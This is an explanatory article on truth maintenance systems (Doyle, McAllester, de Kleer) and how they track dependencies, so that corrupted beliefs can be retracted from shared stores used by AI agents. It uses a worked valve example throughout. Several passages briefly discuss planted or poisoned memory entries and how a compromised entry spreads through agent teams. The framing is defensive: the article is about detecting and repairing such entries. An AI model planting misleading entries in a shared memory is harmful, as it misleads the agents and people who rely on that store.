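# Truth maintenance systems and dependency tracking for retracting corrupted beliefs

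## Shared stores of concepts and what it takes to retract an entry

A truth maintenance system is the part of a reasoning program that records why the program accepts each of its conclusions. When someone withdraws a premise, the system finds the conclusions that needed it and withdraws those too, leaving the rest in place. Researchers in artificial intelligence invented the technique in the 1970s for programs that reasoned alone. In 2026 several groups rebuilt it for the memories of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many sessions. Despite the name, no system of this kind can guarantee that anything it holds is true, as Shapiro (1998) points out in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*. It maintains the relation between beliefs and their reasons.

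That relation matters more when many reasoners share a concept store, a collection of written definitions, findings and procedures that they read, rely on and add to. Examples include an engineering team's wiki and the text an AI agent searches before it starts work. According to Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, agents build their understanding entirely from what a team makes searchable, such as Slack messages, code, documents and meeting notes.

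Reasoners with short contexts, which can take in only a little text at a time, benefit most from a shared store but are least able to check it. The model typically sees only a few entries returned by a search of the agent's memory. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that records what an agent's stored verdicts rest on, notes that the model writing to a memory and the model reading it each see a fixed number of records and never the whole. Such a reader has to take entries on trust. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this trust by having six agents write to a shared store over six rounds, after which a separate reader answered questions from the store alone. Once a false belief had entered the store and nothing there contested it, the reader asserted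 it in 97 to 99 percent of probes, whichever of four model families the team of agents ran on.

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, wanted a store like this before such agents existed. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research group Ought, describes solving hard problems by composing small contributions from people who do not know the big picture. Each has about 15 minutes and can hand sub-questions to others who work under the same limit. Paul Christiano's HCH (recursively, "Humans Consulting HCH") is the limiting case, in which a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine, so the consultations nest without end. Both schemes have difficulty with knowledge that people acquire slowly. In a May 2018 talk, Ought gave the example of a problem halfway through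 a mathematics textbook. A student reaches it with concepts built up on many easier problems, while a collection of 15-minute workers would need an "externalized, explicit alternative", and the speaker was not sure how to make one. In Christiano's stronger version of HCH, workers can also read and write a shared external memory. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, with which Christiano has no major disagreements, suggests that accumulated knowledge would be stored there.

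Mistakes would accumulate in a shared store as well. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, one worker's wrong answer can spoil the final result if the workers who use it are not careful. Ought proposed keeping every worker's page open after the answer had gone out. If somebody later changed an answer, the system would mark as stale the pages that had used it, and another worker would review them. This requires a record of which pages used which answers.

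### A store of eight entries

Suppose a maintenance team of people and software keeps shared notes on a pressurized line. Eight of the entries are about a valve called V.

| Entry | Text | Why the team accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| A | sensor 7 reports in kilopascals | premise |
| B | valve V is rated to 400 kPa | premise |
| C | sensor 7 read 520 on 3 May | premise |
| D | an inspector found V cracked | premise |
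| E | V was overpressured | from A, B and C together |
| F | V is damaged | from E, or from D, or from H |
| H | the line through V leaks | from F |
| G | shut the line | from H |

A premise is an entry that the team accepts without deriving it from other entries. E, F, G and H are derived entries, which the team accepts because of other entries. A justification is a record that certain entries together support another. E has one justification with three members and needs all of them. F has three justifications with one member each, and any one is enough to support it.

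F and H each support the other, which happens easily when several people write entries. One engineer reasoned that a damaged valve would leak and added H. A week later, another found H, thought a leak was good evidence of damage, and recorded H as a reason for F. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem in agent teams, where an agent that restates a belief it has retrieved adds agreement without adding evidence.

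A dependency edge is a recorded link from one entry to another that was derived from it. Edges run from A to E, E to F, F to H and H to G, so all four derived entries are dependents of A, meaning that they can be reached from A by following the edges. B and C helped to produce E but are not dependents of A. An entry's provenance is the wider record of where it came from and what it was derived from.

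Sensor 7 in fact reports in millibars, but nobody on the team knows this. The reading of 520 meant 52 kilopascals, about an eighth of the valve's rating, so V was never overpressured.

### Four kinds of bad entry

A was false from the start. Language models produce such entries unprompted. *MemGuard* (2026), a study of contaminated agent memory, has a category in its error taxonomy for memories the system invented, with "User is a senior PM at Google" as its example.

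A misstated entry misreports a sound source. For example, the inspector's report might have concerned the valve next to V, but whoever filed it wrote down the wrong letter. *MemGuard* also has a category for inferences recorded as fact, such as "User has anxiety disorder" when the user had said something much weaker. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, test two more kinds of misstatement, records attached to the wrong user and summaries that have drifted from the original. In all these cases, someone can go back to the source if the provenance leads there.

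An entry planted to mislead may look better than an honest one, because the planter can word it to agree with the rest of the store and attach justifications that seem convincing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, points to research mapping how a single compromised entry spreads through a society of agents. Finding one planted entry is a reason to check everything else its writer contributed, including entries that no dependency edge connects to it.

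The last kind of entry was true when written but has since become false. If the plant swaps V for a valve rated to 600 kilopascals, B becomes false even though nobody made a mistake. In software, a library's passing verdict can remain on record after the signing key it relied on is no longer valid. Retracting such entries takes some care, because conclusions about the past that depend on them can still be correct. E concerns 3 May, when the old rating applied, so the new valve is no reason to withdraw E. *TRACE* (2026), a system for governing the memory of agent teams, makes the same distinction in a travel example. A confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation tied to the old one, though the recommendation may remain historically correct. A later conversation about trains invalidates nothing, since two entries can share a topic without either depending on the other.

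### Noticing, finding, repairing

Someone has to notice a bad entry, find its dependents and repair them. A truth maintenance system finds the dependents, but it helps someone notice the bad entry only when a contradiction appears.

Nothing in the example store contradicts A. A pressure of 520 kilopascals is plausible and exceeds the rating, and an inspector did report a crack, so the false account looks credible. If a technician then adds that a portable gauge showed 52 kilopascals on the same line at the same moment, the store becomes inconsistent. The system can trace the conflict to three possible culprits, A, C and the gauge reading, but it cannot determine which is wrong. Shapiro regards choosing the culprit as much less clear than finding the candidates. SNeBR, a system he built with João Martins, presented all the candidates and left the decision to the user.

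A modern agent can fail in the same place. *PhysScope* (2026), which answers physics problems using a memory of what it has read from images, records the source of each reading and can invalidate decisions based on that reading. In one documented failure, the agent misread a premise. Invalidation starts when a new reading replaces an old one, but no new reading replaced the mistaken one, so it never started. The agent had a record of where the reading came from, but could not tell from that record whether the reading was correct.

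Even if somebody finds out about sensor 7, deleting only A would achieve little, because its content has already passed into E and from there into the reasons for shutting the line. *Always-On Agents* treats this as an acute open problem for shared memory, where a contributor's retraction must reach every derived copy across every agent that read the original. The rollback method of Wang and colleagues follows recorded edges forward from the faulty memory in the same way whether the record is poisoned, stale or misattributed. It relies on a separate detector for the diagnosis.

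Following edges works only if someone recorded them. The engineer who wrote E could easily have cited the rating and the reading but left out the unit, which everybody took for granted. Edge recall, the share of true dependencies that the writers recorded, would then be seven out of eight, or 88 percent. Even with recall that high, withdrawing A would change nothing else in the store, because the missing edge is the only one that leads out of A.

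To repair the error after withdrawing E, someone still has to learn the right unit, convert the reading to find the actual pressure, and compare it with the rating. As Shapiro explains, theorists of belief revision separate these two steps. Contraction removes a belief, while revision adds one that conflicts with the store and adjusts the other beliefs to restore consistency.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, put numbers on the gap. They studied assistants that store values a language model has worked out from a person's records, such as a list of "important contacts" under that person's own definition of important. Then they changed the definition. One memory never noticed, and 7.5 percent of the values it served for the affected items were right. Another noticed nearly every change and had the model work the values out again, and 6.7 percent were right. A score on final answers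 would rate the two about equal. To pull them apart, the study counts three things: *m*, the share of changed items that the memory failed to invalidate; *r*, the share of re-derived items that came out right; and *a*, the share of right answers among the changed items that it did not invalidate. Accuracy on the changed items is then

(1 − *m*)*r* + *m a*.

For the memory that never detected the change, *m* is 1 and the outcome depends only on *a*. For the other, *m* is close to 0 and the outcome depends almost entirely on *r*. Detection here includes both recognizing a change and finding what it affects. The four open-weight models in the study re-derived at most a quarter of such changed values correctly, against at least 91 percent for exact recomputation. A Claude model given every relevant record came close to exact recomputation, so the weakness is partly due to the model and how much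 it is given to read.

*STALE* (2026), a benchmark with 400 scenarios in which later events undercut an earlier memory, found that a model can recognize a memory as outdated and still not apply the updated belief in its answer.

### Too little and too much

Retracting an entry means no longer accepting it. It does not require accepting the entry's negation or erasing its text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, keep superseded records because answering questions about the past may still require them.

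Retraction can fail by leaving an entry in use after it has lost its support (under-retraction) or by withdrawing an entry that still has good support (over-retraction). *PACMI* scores memory systems on both errors, which it calls under-invalidation and over-invalidation, and its test cases include decoys that closely resemble the bad entry but don't depend on it. C is such a decoy. It mentions sensor 7, as A does, so a clean-up based on wording would probably remove it, even though the sensor really did show 520. "Shut the line" shares no wording with A but depends on it.

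Now withdraw A and nothing else. Which of the other seven entries should go?

Retracting A leaves only E without support, because E's one justification needed A. F loses E as a reason but still has D, the crack the inspector found, so H and G keep their support as well. Withdrawing every dependent of A would cancel the order to shut the line while a cracked valve was still in it.

A system can also make the opposite mistake with the same entry. The rollback method of Wang and colleagues keeps an affected claim if at least one of its direct sources is unaffected, a test they describe as deliberately lenient. It would keep E because E also cites B and C, which are both unaffected. But a rating and a number cannot establish overpressure without a unit. E needs all three together, and the test treats each as sufficient alone.

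Next, suppose the inspector's report did concern the neighboring valve, and the team withdraws D as well. What should go this time?

With A and D gone, the system also removes F, H and G, which leaves only B and C. F has a third justification, H, but H is in the store only because of F. Support is well-founded when it traces back to premises without passing through the supported entry itself, and without A and D, neither F nor H has well-founded support.

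A program can get both answers right by ignoring what the store currently accepts and rebuilding it. It starts with the remaining premises, adds any entry with a justification whose members have all been accepted, and repeats until it can add nothing more. From B, C and D, it adds F, then H, then G. From B and C, it adds nothing. If the program instead checked the existing entries one at a time and kept each that still had an accepted reason, it would keep F, H and G in the second case, and the line would stay shut because of two notes that cite each other. Rebuilding is quick with eight entries, but in a large store the difficulty is reaching the same answer without rechecking everything the withdrawal could not have affected.

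## Doyle's justification-based system

Jon Doyle, a graduate student at MIT in the mid-1970s, took up this difficulty from a program that analyzed electronic circuits and did recheck everything. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976; journal version 1977) describes the program's set of rules, called EL. Each rule waited for certain facts to appear in a database and then added a new fact that followed from them. The program attached a justification to every deduced fact, naming the earlier facts and the rule that produced it. Users could read the justifications to see where a result came from, and the program used them to decide what to undo when a line of reasoning failed.

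Sussman (1977), in *Electrical Design*, treats circuit design as making a plan that is almost right and then removing its bugs. To locate a bug, the designer needs an analysis that lists the exact assumptions each result depends on.

After a failure, many earlier problem solvers simply undid their most recent choice. *Building Problem Solvers* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1993) illustrates the wasted work with a designer who must pick one of two strategies, one of two materials and one of two rules for sizing the parts. The first strategy clashes with the first material, and the second strategy clashes with the first sizing rule, so four of the eight combinations work. A program that begins with the first option in each pair fails, returns to its latest choice and tries the other sizing rule. That can't help, because the clash is between the strategy and the material. The program may also repeat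 a long stress calculation when the strategy changes, even though the calculation depends only on the material and the sizing. A program that records justifications can go straight back to the choice of material and keep the calculation. Stallman and Sussman called this dependency-directed backtracking.

*The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning* (Doyle, 1976) reports that Stallman and Sussman's program originally kept a single derivation for each fact, which allowed backtracking to leave facts supporting one another in a circle, as F and H do in the valve store. ARS, the language in which they wrote the rules, therefore kept every derivation. Whenever a fact lost its support, a process called fact garbage collection searched the entire database for a non-circular derivation of each fact. Doyle proposed examining only the facts whose support the change might have affected.

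### A module that cannot read the entries

Doyle made the record-keeping a separate program, which he described in a 1978 master's thesis and a 1979 journal article. In *Truth Maintenance* (1990), McAllester judged that the thesis's seminal idea was the independent module, more than any mechanism inside it.

The problem solver does all the reasoning. When it reaches a conclusion that matters, it passes the module a justification. The module works out which entries to accept from all the justifications it holds, without access to what the entries mean. For E, it stores only the fact that A, B and C together support E. If the engineer had compared 520 with 400 and wrongly concluded that the pressure was safe, the module would have stored that conclusion in the same way.

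This suits a shared store, where the problem solvers are the people and programs that write entries. They can reason by different methods as long as each reports what it used, including rules and definitions as well as findings. Forbus and de Kleer give inference rules their own nodes, so that a conclusion can depend on the rule as well as on the facts. The valve team could likewise add an entry defining overpressure as any pressure above the rating, and list it as a fourth member of E's justification. Without that entry, a later correction to the definition would not propagate to E.

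A truth maintenance system isn't always worth using. Forbus and de Kleer point out that the technique assumes looking up an old conclusion takes less work than deriving it again, which is often false for simple inferences. Storing conclusions makes more sense when a language model draws them, since each requires a call to the model and, in the *MemShift* tests, the open-weight models usually got the re-derived values wrong. Forbus and de Kleer also warn against using the technique in programs that delete facts often and arbitrarily. The system keeps any entry that still has a good justification, so a user has to defeat the justification before removing the entry. Old justifications also stay in the database in case their members are believed again, so it gradually fills with irrelevant material.

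### Reasons with exceptions

The basic record in Doyle's system is the support-list justification. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, writes it as

⟨*I* | *O* → *c*⟩,

where *I* is the in-list, *O* the out-list and *c* the entry supported. An entry is *in* when the module currently accepts it and *out* when it does not. The justification is valid when every member of *I* is *in* and every member of *O* is *out*. E's justification has A, B and C in its in-list and nothing in its out-list. A premise has a justification with both lists empty, which is always valid.

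The out-list expresses "unless there is evidence to the contrary". Suppose the team adds an entry X, "the unit of sensor 7 is in doubt", and replaces A's premise justification with one that has an empty in-list and X in the out-list. While nobody has a reason for X, X is *out* and A is *in*. If a technician supplies a reason, X becomes *in* and A becomes *out*. Doyle represented assumptions this way, as entries a program accepts because it does not believe something else.

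Beck notes that Doyle provided no explicit operation for removing a justification, but that a writer can get the same effect through its out-list. The writer puts a new entry there, meaning "this justification is withdrawn", and accepts that entry when the justification should no longer count. To reinstate the justification, the writer has to add a fresh copy with another such entry, so the store grows with every change of mind. Beck supplies a removal procedure to avoid this. The out-list method is clumsier, but it has one advantage for a shared store, because the withdrawal is itself an entry, with reasons that other people can read and dispute.

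*Out* does not mean false. To represent falsehood, a problem solver needs a second entry for the negation, and each entry can be *in* or *out* independently. If "V is damaged" is *in* and "V is undamaged" is *out*, the store treats the damage as a fact. If both are *out*, the question is open. Both are *out* after the team withdraws A and D, because nobody has examined V. A reader who took *out* to mean false would conclude without evidence that V is undamaged.

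Both entries can also be *in*, and the module leaves them there unless the problem solver has marked the combination as a contradiction. Partly for this reason, Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, preferred the name "reason maintenance" as less deceptive. His program makes sure that the accepted entries fit the recorded reasons, but it does not check the entries for logical consistency.

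Beck gives an exact definition of fitting the reasons. Let *M* be the set of entries that are *in*.

- *M* is closed if it contains the consequent of every justification that is valid in *M*.
- *M* is founded if its members can be put in an order *n*₁ < *n*₂ < … < *n*ₖ such that each has a valid justification whose in-list members all come earlier.
- *M* is admissible if it is both closed and founded.

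After the team withdraws A and D, the set {B, C, F, G, H} is closed but not founded, because F would have to come after H in the order and H after F. The set {B, C} is both closed and founded. Judged by the recorded reasons alone, a set that is not closed shows over-retraction, since it lacks an entry with a valid justification, and a set that is not founded shows under-retraction. Under the foundations approach, an agent should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. Doyle later defended this approach in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992).

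### Relabeling the valve store

Forbus and de Kleer describe the procedure for a simplified system without out-lists. For each derived entry that is *in*, the system marks one valid justification as the entry's current support, and these marked justifications never form a circle. Suppose F's current support is E, because the engineer recorded the overpressure before the inspector found the crack.

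When the team withdraws A, the module makes two passes. In the first, it puts *out* A and every entry whose current support includes A, directly or through other entries. In the second, it checks each of these entries for another justification whose members are all *in*. If it finds one, it puts the entry back *in* and checks whether other entries can now come back *in* as a result.

| Entry | Before | A withdrawn, after first pass | A withdrawn, after second pass | D withdrawn too |
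|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | in | out | out | out |
| B | in | in | in | in |
| C | in | in | in | in |
| D | in | in | in | out |
| E | in, from A, B and C | out | out | out |
| F | in, from E | out | in, from D | out |
| H | in, from F | out | in, from F | out |
| G | in, from H | out | in, from H | out |

In the second pass, the module finds no other support for E, but it finds that D, the inspector's crack, supports F. Once F is *in*, H and G follow. The module never touches B or C, and even in a store of a million entries it would revisit only those that rested on A through current supports.

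Then the team withdraws D. F now depends on D, so the first pass puts D, F, H and G *out*. In the second pass, F stays *out* because its three possible reasons, E, D and H, are all *out*. H and G also stay *out*, since H's only reason is F and G's only reason is H. That leaves B and C, the same result as rebuilding from the premises.

Forbus and de Kleer warn against doing this in a single pass that looks for an alternative as soon as an entry loses its support. In the valve store, the resulting mistake could go unnoticed for a while. When E goes *out*, the program might find H before D and mark H as F's new support. Every status would still be correct, since F does belong *in*. But F and H now support each other, so when the team withdraws D a month later, both stay *in* and the line stays shut.

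The module's workload depends on which supports it has marked. If the inspector had filed first, F would rest on D, and withdrawing A would put only E *out*. The order in which justifications arrive changes the explanation the module gives for the entries that finish *in*, but according to the textbook it doesn't change which entries those are.

Between the two passes, the order to shut the line is *out*, even though the store contains good grounds for it throughout. A program that reads the store then might open the line. Forbus and de Kleer's code is unsafe if someone interrupts an update or several processes use it at once, and they treat proper locking as beyond their scope. That was reasonable for a module serving one problem solver, but a store with many readers would need to hide the intermediate state from them.

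Doyle's own procedure also has to handle out-lists, where an entry going *out* can bring another one *in*. In Beck's reconstruction, the module first marks every entry that the change might affect as unknown. Where it can, it then puts entries with a valid justification *in* and entries whose justifications have all failed *out*. After the team withdraws D, this leaves F, H and G unknown, because F and H depend on each other. The module then puts a remaining entry *in* only if it has a justification whose in-list members are all *in* already and whose out-list members are not *in*. F has no such justification, so it goes *out*, and H and G go *out* as a result.

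### From a contradiction back to its assumptions

Dependency-directed backtracking is for cases where the team knows that something is wrong but not which entry to withdraw. Suppose the technician's portable-gauge reading, K, conflicts with A and C. The problem solver records that A, C and K together support a contradiction, a special entry that should never be *in*.

When the contradiction is labeled *in*, the module follows current supports backward until it reaches assumptions. Suppose the team holds all three entries as assumptions, each with its own exception in an out-list. The module then has three candidates for the culprit. Doyle's program chose one with a heuristic based on the structure of the arguments behind the contradiction. The textbook's basic version prints the list and waits for a person to choose.

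Suppose Doyle's program picks A. It records that A, C and K lead to a contradiction, using a second kind of justification that he called a conditional proof. This record holds whether or not the module currently accepts the three entries. Doyle (1977) explains in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* that it lets the program avoid the same failure later. The program then puts A *out* by using this record, together with C and K, as a reason for X, the doubt about the unit. If the team finds that the gauge is broken and withdraws K, X loses its reason, and A and E come back *in* without anyone having to remember why they went *out*.

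Beck describes a drawback of Doyle's method in terms of admissible sets. The set the program reaches is admissible once it has added its new justifications, but may not be admissible under the original ones. In the valve store, nobody had questioned the unit. The program added a reason to doubt it because doing so removed the contradiction. If it had rejected K instead, an accurate measurement would have gone *out* and the false unit would have stayed. In either case, the new justification would look like any other to later readers, so a shared store ought to mark it as the program's guess.

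Withdrawing one assumption may also not be enough, because the module traces only the contradiction's current support, and an entry can have exponentially many alternative explanations. If the team had also recorded a second conflict, such as one between the overpressure and a pressure log, withdrawing K would not resolve it, and the module would have to start again.

### Loops of exceptions

Without out-lists there is exactly one admissible set for any collection of justifications. Out-lists can produce several, or none.

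Suppose one engineer writes that pump 1 is on duty unless pump 2 is, and another writes that pump 2 is on duty unless pump 1 is. In an admissible state, the store accepts exactly one of these entries. If an update elsewhere forces the module to relabel the pair, it might switch from pump 1 to pump 2 although no evidence about the pumps has changed. Doyle wanted his program to move to the admissible state that differed from the old one in the fewest elements, but he did not know whether any efficient procedure could guarantee that. His program approximated this goal, always reaching an admissible state but sometimes changing more than necessary.

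An entry with itself in its out-list has no consistent status. For example, someone might turn the instruction "if no inspection of V is scheduled, schedule one" into a justification for the entry "an inspection of V is scheduled", with that same entry in the out-list. If the entry is *out*, the justification is valid and the entry should be *in*, but if it is *in*, the justification fails and the entry has no support. The same happens in longer loops when the number of out-list links around the loop is odd and nothing outside the loop determines the status of its entries.

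Doyle's algorithm handles these cases badly. Beck shows that it marks the entry in the inspection note *in*, with itself as its own support. The algorithm runs forever on two entries if the first holds unless the second does and the second holds because the first does. Beck also found a case where an admissible set exists but the program can still loop forever if it keeps trying entries in an unlucky order. Shuffling the order fixes this last problem.

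In his 1976 proposal, Doyle had been unable to construct a natural example of a loop with no solution, and he was not worried about how much work it would take to find one. That confidence makes sense for a program with a single author, but in a shared store, two people can each add a sensible exception without either noticing that the exceptions together form a loop.

Charles Elkan proved in 1990 that deciding whether a set of justifications with out-lists has any admissible set is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. As Beck restates Elkan's results, the problem is just as hard when one starts from an admissible set and adds a single justification. Doyle had made a similar remark in 1976 about a more general notation, where a reason could be any Boolean function of other entries' statuses.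 In 1983 he showed that checking a proposed state of his finished system takes at most cubic time in the number of possible elements, but he did not know whether a program could construct one in polynomial time.

Forbus and de Kleer call systems with out-lists surprisingly hard to use and omit them from their textbook. A shared store could still use out-lists for withdrawal notes. As long as nobody derives those notes from other entries, they cannot be part of a loop, and relabeling stays easy.

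### Constraints that work in both directions

David McAllester's logic-based truth maintenance system drops out-lists and adds negation. Each entry is true, false or unknown, and the problem solver supplies constraints, which are logical formulas about the entries. To find what follows from a set of premises, the module labels the premises, then repeatedly adds any new label that follows from the existing labels and a single constraint. McAllester calls this Boolean constraint propagation.

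E's justification becomes the constraint "if A, B and C, then E". An equivalent way to write it is as a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold:

not-A or not-B or not-C or E.

When A, B and C are true, propagation makes E true, as before. But the clause also allows inference from E back to A. Suppose the team has not specified the unit of sensor 7, and a strain gauge on the valve body shows that V was never overpressured. E is then false while B and C are true, so the clause can hold only if A is false, and the module derives that sensor 7 does not report in kilopascals. A support-list justification could not produce that conclusion, because it only runs from A, B and C to E. If the team had entered A as a premise, the same evidence would have produced a contradiction, with A, B, C and the strain-gauge finding as the candidates for retraction.

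When every constraint is a clause, propagation finishes in time proportional to the total size of the constraints. It is this fast because it doesn't find every conclusion. For example, Q follows from "P implies Q" and "not-P implies Q" whether P is true or false. But while P is unknown, neither constraint gives Q by itself, so propagation never labels Q. Finding everything that follows from a set of constraints is coNP-complete, and no efficient method is known.

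Doyle's system can drop a conclusion that still holds when someone retracts an entry. Let P be "sensor 7 reports in kilopascals" and Q be "the team must shut the line". If P is true, the team must shut the line to inspect an overpressured valve. If P is false, they must shut it to recalibrate the sensor. While P is a premise, Q is true. When the team withdraws P without replacing it, Q becomes unknown, although the line should be shut either way. A full logical analysis would avoid this over-retraction.

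In the interface McAllester describes, users can add and withdraw premises but can never remove a constraint. A team that might later doubt a constraint would have to build a condition into it, such as "if this rule is sound", and make that condition a premise. He compares two ways of withdrawing premises. One relabels only what changed. The other keeps premises in a stack, and undoing the top one takes very little computation because the module has a list of the labels added with it. To reach an old premise, though, the module has to undo everything above it and then put most of that back. The stack therefore works well when the premises likely to change sit near the top. People often discover a bad entry in a shared store long after others have built on it, so it would tend to lie deep in the stack.

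Doyle's module and McAllester's both hold one set of statuses at a time. To compare what follows if sensor 7 reports in kilopascals or in millibars, the team would have to switch the premise and relabel the store each time. This was one of Johan de Kleer's complaints about Doyle's design.

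## De Kleer's assumption-based system

De Kleer, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, wrote programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every part works, predicts the voltages that should follow, and narrows down the fault when two predictions disagree. It needs to keep contradictory predictions at the same time, which Doyle's module did not allow. *An Assumption-based TMS* (De Kleer, 1986) lists the problems with the earlier systems and describes one that keeps all the alternatives at once.

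The earlier systems held only one set of statuses, so a contradiction stopped more work than it should have. If the unit of sensor 7 and the portable gauge's reading can't both be right, no conclusion should rest on both, but conclusions from either one alone are still useful. Doyle's system puts one of them *out* and works only with the other. Trying a different assumption was also awkward. According to de Kleer, the only direct way to do it was to introduce a contradiction, which could not then be removed, and the program could not name an earlier state and return to it.

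Switching also lost or repeated work. Suppose a program has assumed that sensor 7 reports in kilopascals, and must do two long calculations on valve V, for metal fatigue and seal wear, neither of which uses the unit. It finishes the fatigue calculation, runs into the contradiction with the gauge, and switches to millibars before starting the seal calculation. If it then continues from what it has stored, it keeps the fatigue result but misses the seal result, and if it restarts its rules, it does the fatigue calculation twice. De Kleer reviews four ways around this problem and finds none completely satisfactory.

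### What a label contains

De Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS) replaces the status of each entry with a list of the assumptions the entry could rest on. An assumption here is a premise that the team may give up and that the system tracks by name. In the valve store, A, B, C and D are all assumptions.

De Kleer distinguishes the decision to assume something from the entry assumed, so several entries can depend on one decision. A team worried about planted entries could make everything a contractor wrote depend on the assumption "this contractor's notes are honest", and then retract it all together by dropping that assumption.

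The other terms build on this one.

- An environment is a set of assumptions taken together, such as {A, B, C}. An entry *n* holds in an environment *v* if it follows from *v* and the recorded justifications *J*, written *v*, *J* ⊢ *n*.
- A nogood is an environment that leads to a contradiction. Every larger environment that contains it is contradictory too, so the system stores only the smallest ones.
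- A context is a consistent environment together with everything that follows from it.
- The label of an entry is a list of environments in which it holds.

Four assumptions allow up to 16 contexts, and a thousand allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The system never lists them. It maintains the labels instead, and guarantees that each one has four properties:

- consistent: no environment in the label is contradictory;
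- sound: the entry follows from every environment in the label;
- complete: every consistent environment in which the entry holds contains at least one environment from the label;
- minimal: no environment in the label contains another.

An entry holds in a consistent environment exactly when some environment in its label is a subset of that environment. An entry that is not open to doubt has the empty environment in its label, since it holds under any assumptions. An entry without support has an empty label. Database researchers later devised a similar annotation, the provenance polynomial.

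### Labeling the valve store

The system does its work when a justification arrives. Suppose the new justification has members *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ and supports *n*.

1. Choose one environment from the label of each member and take the union of the chosen environments. Do this for every possible choice.
2. Discard any union that contains a nogood.
3. Add the remaining unions to the label of *n*, then delete every environment that contains another.
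4. If the label of *n* has changed, repeat the procedure for each justification that has *n* as a member.

If *n* is the special entry for a contradiction, the system instead stores the new environments as nogoods and removes them, along with any environment that contains one of them, from every label.

At the start, each assumption has itself as its label, so A has {A}. The justifications of the valve store might then arrive in this order:

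| Justification added | Effect on labels |
|---|---|
| A, B and C support E | E gets {A, B, C} |
| E supports F | F gets {A, B, C} |
| F supports H | H gets {A, B, C} |
| H supports G | G gets {A, B, C} |
| D supports F | F, H and G each gain {D} |
| H supports F | none |

The last line is the loop that forced Doyle's module to make two passes. De Kleer's system handles it without special treatment. H can only pass back to F the environments that it got from F, so F's label stays the same and the procedure stops. If F and H had no support besides each other, both labels would be empty. The order of arrival doesn't affect the final labels, whereas in Doyle's system it decided which support the module marked as current.

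If the reader distrusts A, the remaining assumptions are {B, C, D}. E fails because its only environment, {A, B, C}, isn't a subset of that set. F, H and G still hold because the environment {D} is a subset. If the reader distrusts D as well, only {B, C} remains and all four derived entries fail. Doyle's module reached the same answers by relabeling, but here no label has changed. De Kleer's program stores each environment as a row of bits, one for each assumption, so a subset test takes very little computation.

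Readers who distrust an assumption now leave it out of their query instead of changing the store. One reader can leave out A while another keeps it, and neither will see the order to shut the line partway through a relabeling. Readers still need protection while someone adds a justification, because the labels may be inconsistent or incomplete until the update finishes.

This makes adding information more work. When the inspector's report arrived, F was already *in*, so Doyle's module would have recorded the new reason and left the statuses unchanged. The ATMS had to change three labels, in case someone later asked about a set of assumptions without A.

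Leaving A out of a question works only for readers who know that A is in doubt. To withdraw it for everyone, the team can declare {A} a nogood. The system then deletes every environment that contains A, which leaves E with no environments and F, H and G with only {D}. Reversing this takes a lot of computation, because the system would have to remove the nogood, put back any larger nogoods that it had made redundant, and possibly recompute every label in the store. For this reason, de Kleer calls removing a justification directly a bad idea. He recommends adding an extra assumption to any justification that someone might later doubt. For E, the assumption could be "the engineer compared the figures correctly". The team can then contradict that assumption without deleting the justification.

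### Living with a contradiction

The portable gauge's reading of 52 kilopascals becomes a fifth assumption, K. It conflicts with A and C, so the system records the nogood {A, C, K}. None of the labels contains all three, so every entry keeps its label, and the system only rules out combining the three assumptions. If someone derived from E and K that the pressure varies tenfold along the line, the new entry would need {A, B, C, K}. That set contains the nogood, so the entry's label would be empty.

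The team can also see which conclusions depend on how it settles the dispute. To avoid a contradiction while keeping as many of the five assumptions as possible, it can drop only one of A, C or K. E holds only if the team drops K. F, H and G hold in all three cases, because each case keeps D. The team can therefore shut the line first and investigate the sensor afterwards.

### From nogoods to culprits

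At least one assumption in a nogood is wrong, and several nogoods together can narrow the search for the wrong ones. De Kleer and Williams (1987) showed this in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* with the General Diagnostic Engine, a program whose assumptions are that the individual parts of a device work.

One of their examples is a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. Given the inputs, each multiplier should output 6. Add1 adds the outputs of Mul1 and Mul2, and Add2 adds those of Mul2 and Mul3, so both adders should output 12. A technician measures 10 at Add1 and 12 at Add2.

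The prediction of 12 at Add1 relied on three parts working, but the measurement was 10, so {Mul1, Mul2, Add1} is a nogood. The measurement at Add2 looks correct, but it produces a nogood too. If Mul1 and Add1 work, Mul2 must have put out 4 to give the 10 at Add1. If Mul3 and Add2 also work, Add2 should show 4 + 6 = 10, but it shows 12. At least one of {Mul1, Mul3, Add1, Add2} must therefore be broken.

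A candidate is a set of parts whose failure would account for all the nogoods, so it must share a member with each. Before any measurement there were 2⁵ = 32 candidates, including the one in which nothing is broken. Now there are four minimal ones: Add1 alone, Mul1 alone, Mul2 with Mul3, and Mul2 with Add2. Mul2 can't be the only broken part because it isn't in the second nogood.

The valve store produces the same pattern. Let S be the strain gauge's finding that V was never overpressured. S contradicts E, whose label is {A, B, C}, so {A, B, C, S} becomes a nogood alongside {A, C, K}. The minimal candidates are A alone, C alone, K with B, and K with S. That is, the unit is wrong, the reading of 520 is wrong, or the portable gauge is wrong together with either B or S.

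A and C appear in both nogoods, and further conflicts that involve both of them will never tell them apart. The team needs a check that bears on one without the other, such as the data sheet for sensor 7 or its raw log. For circuits, de Kleer and Williams choose the next measurement by calculating how far it should reduce the entropy of the candidates,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

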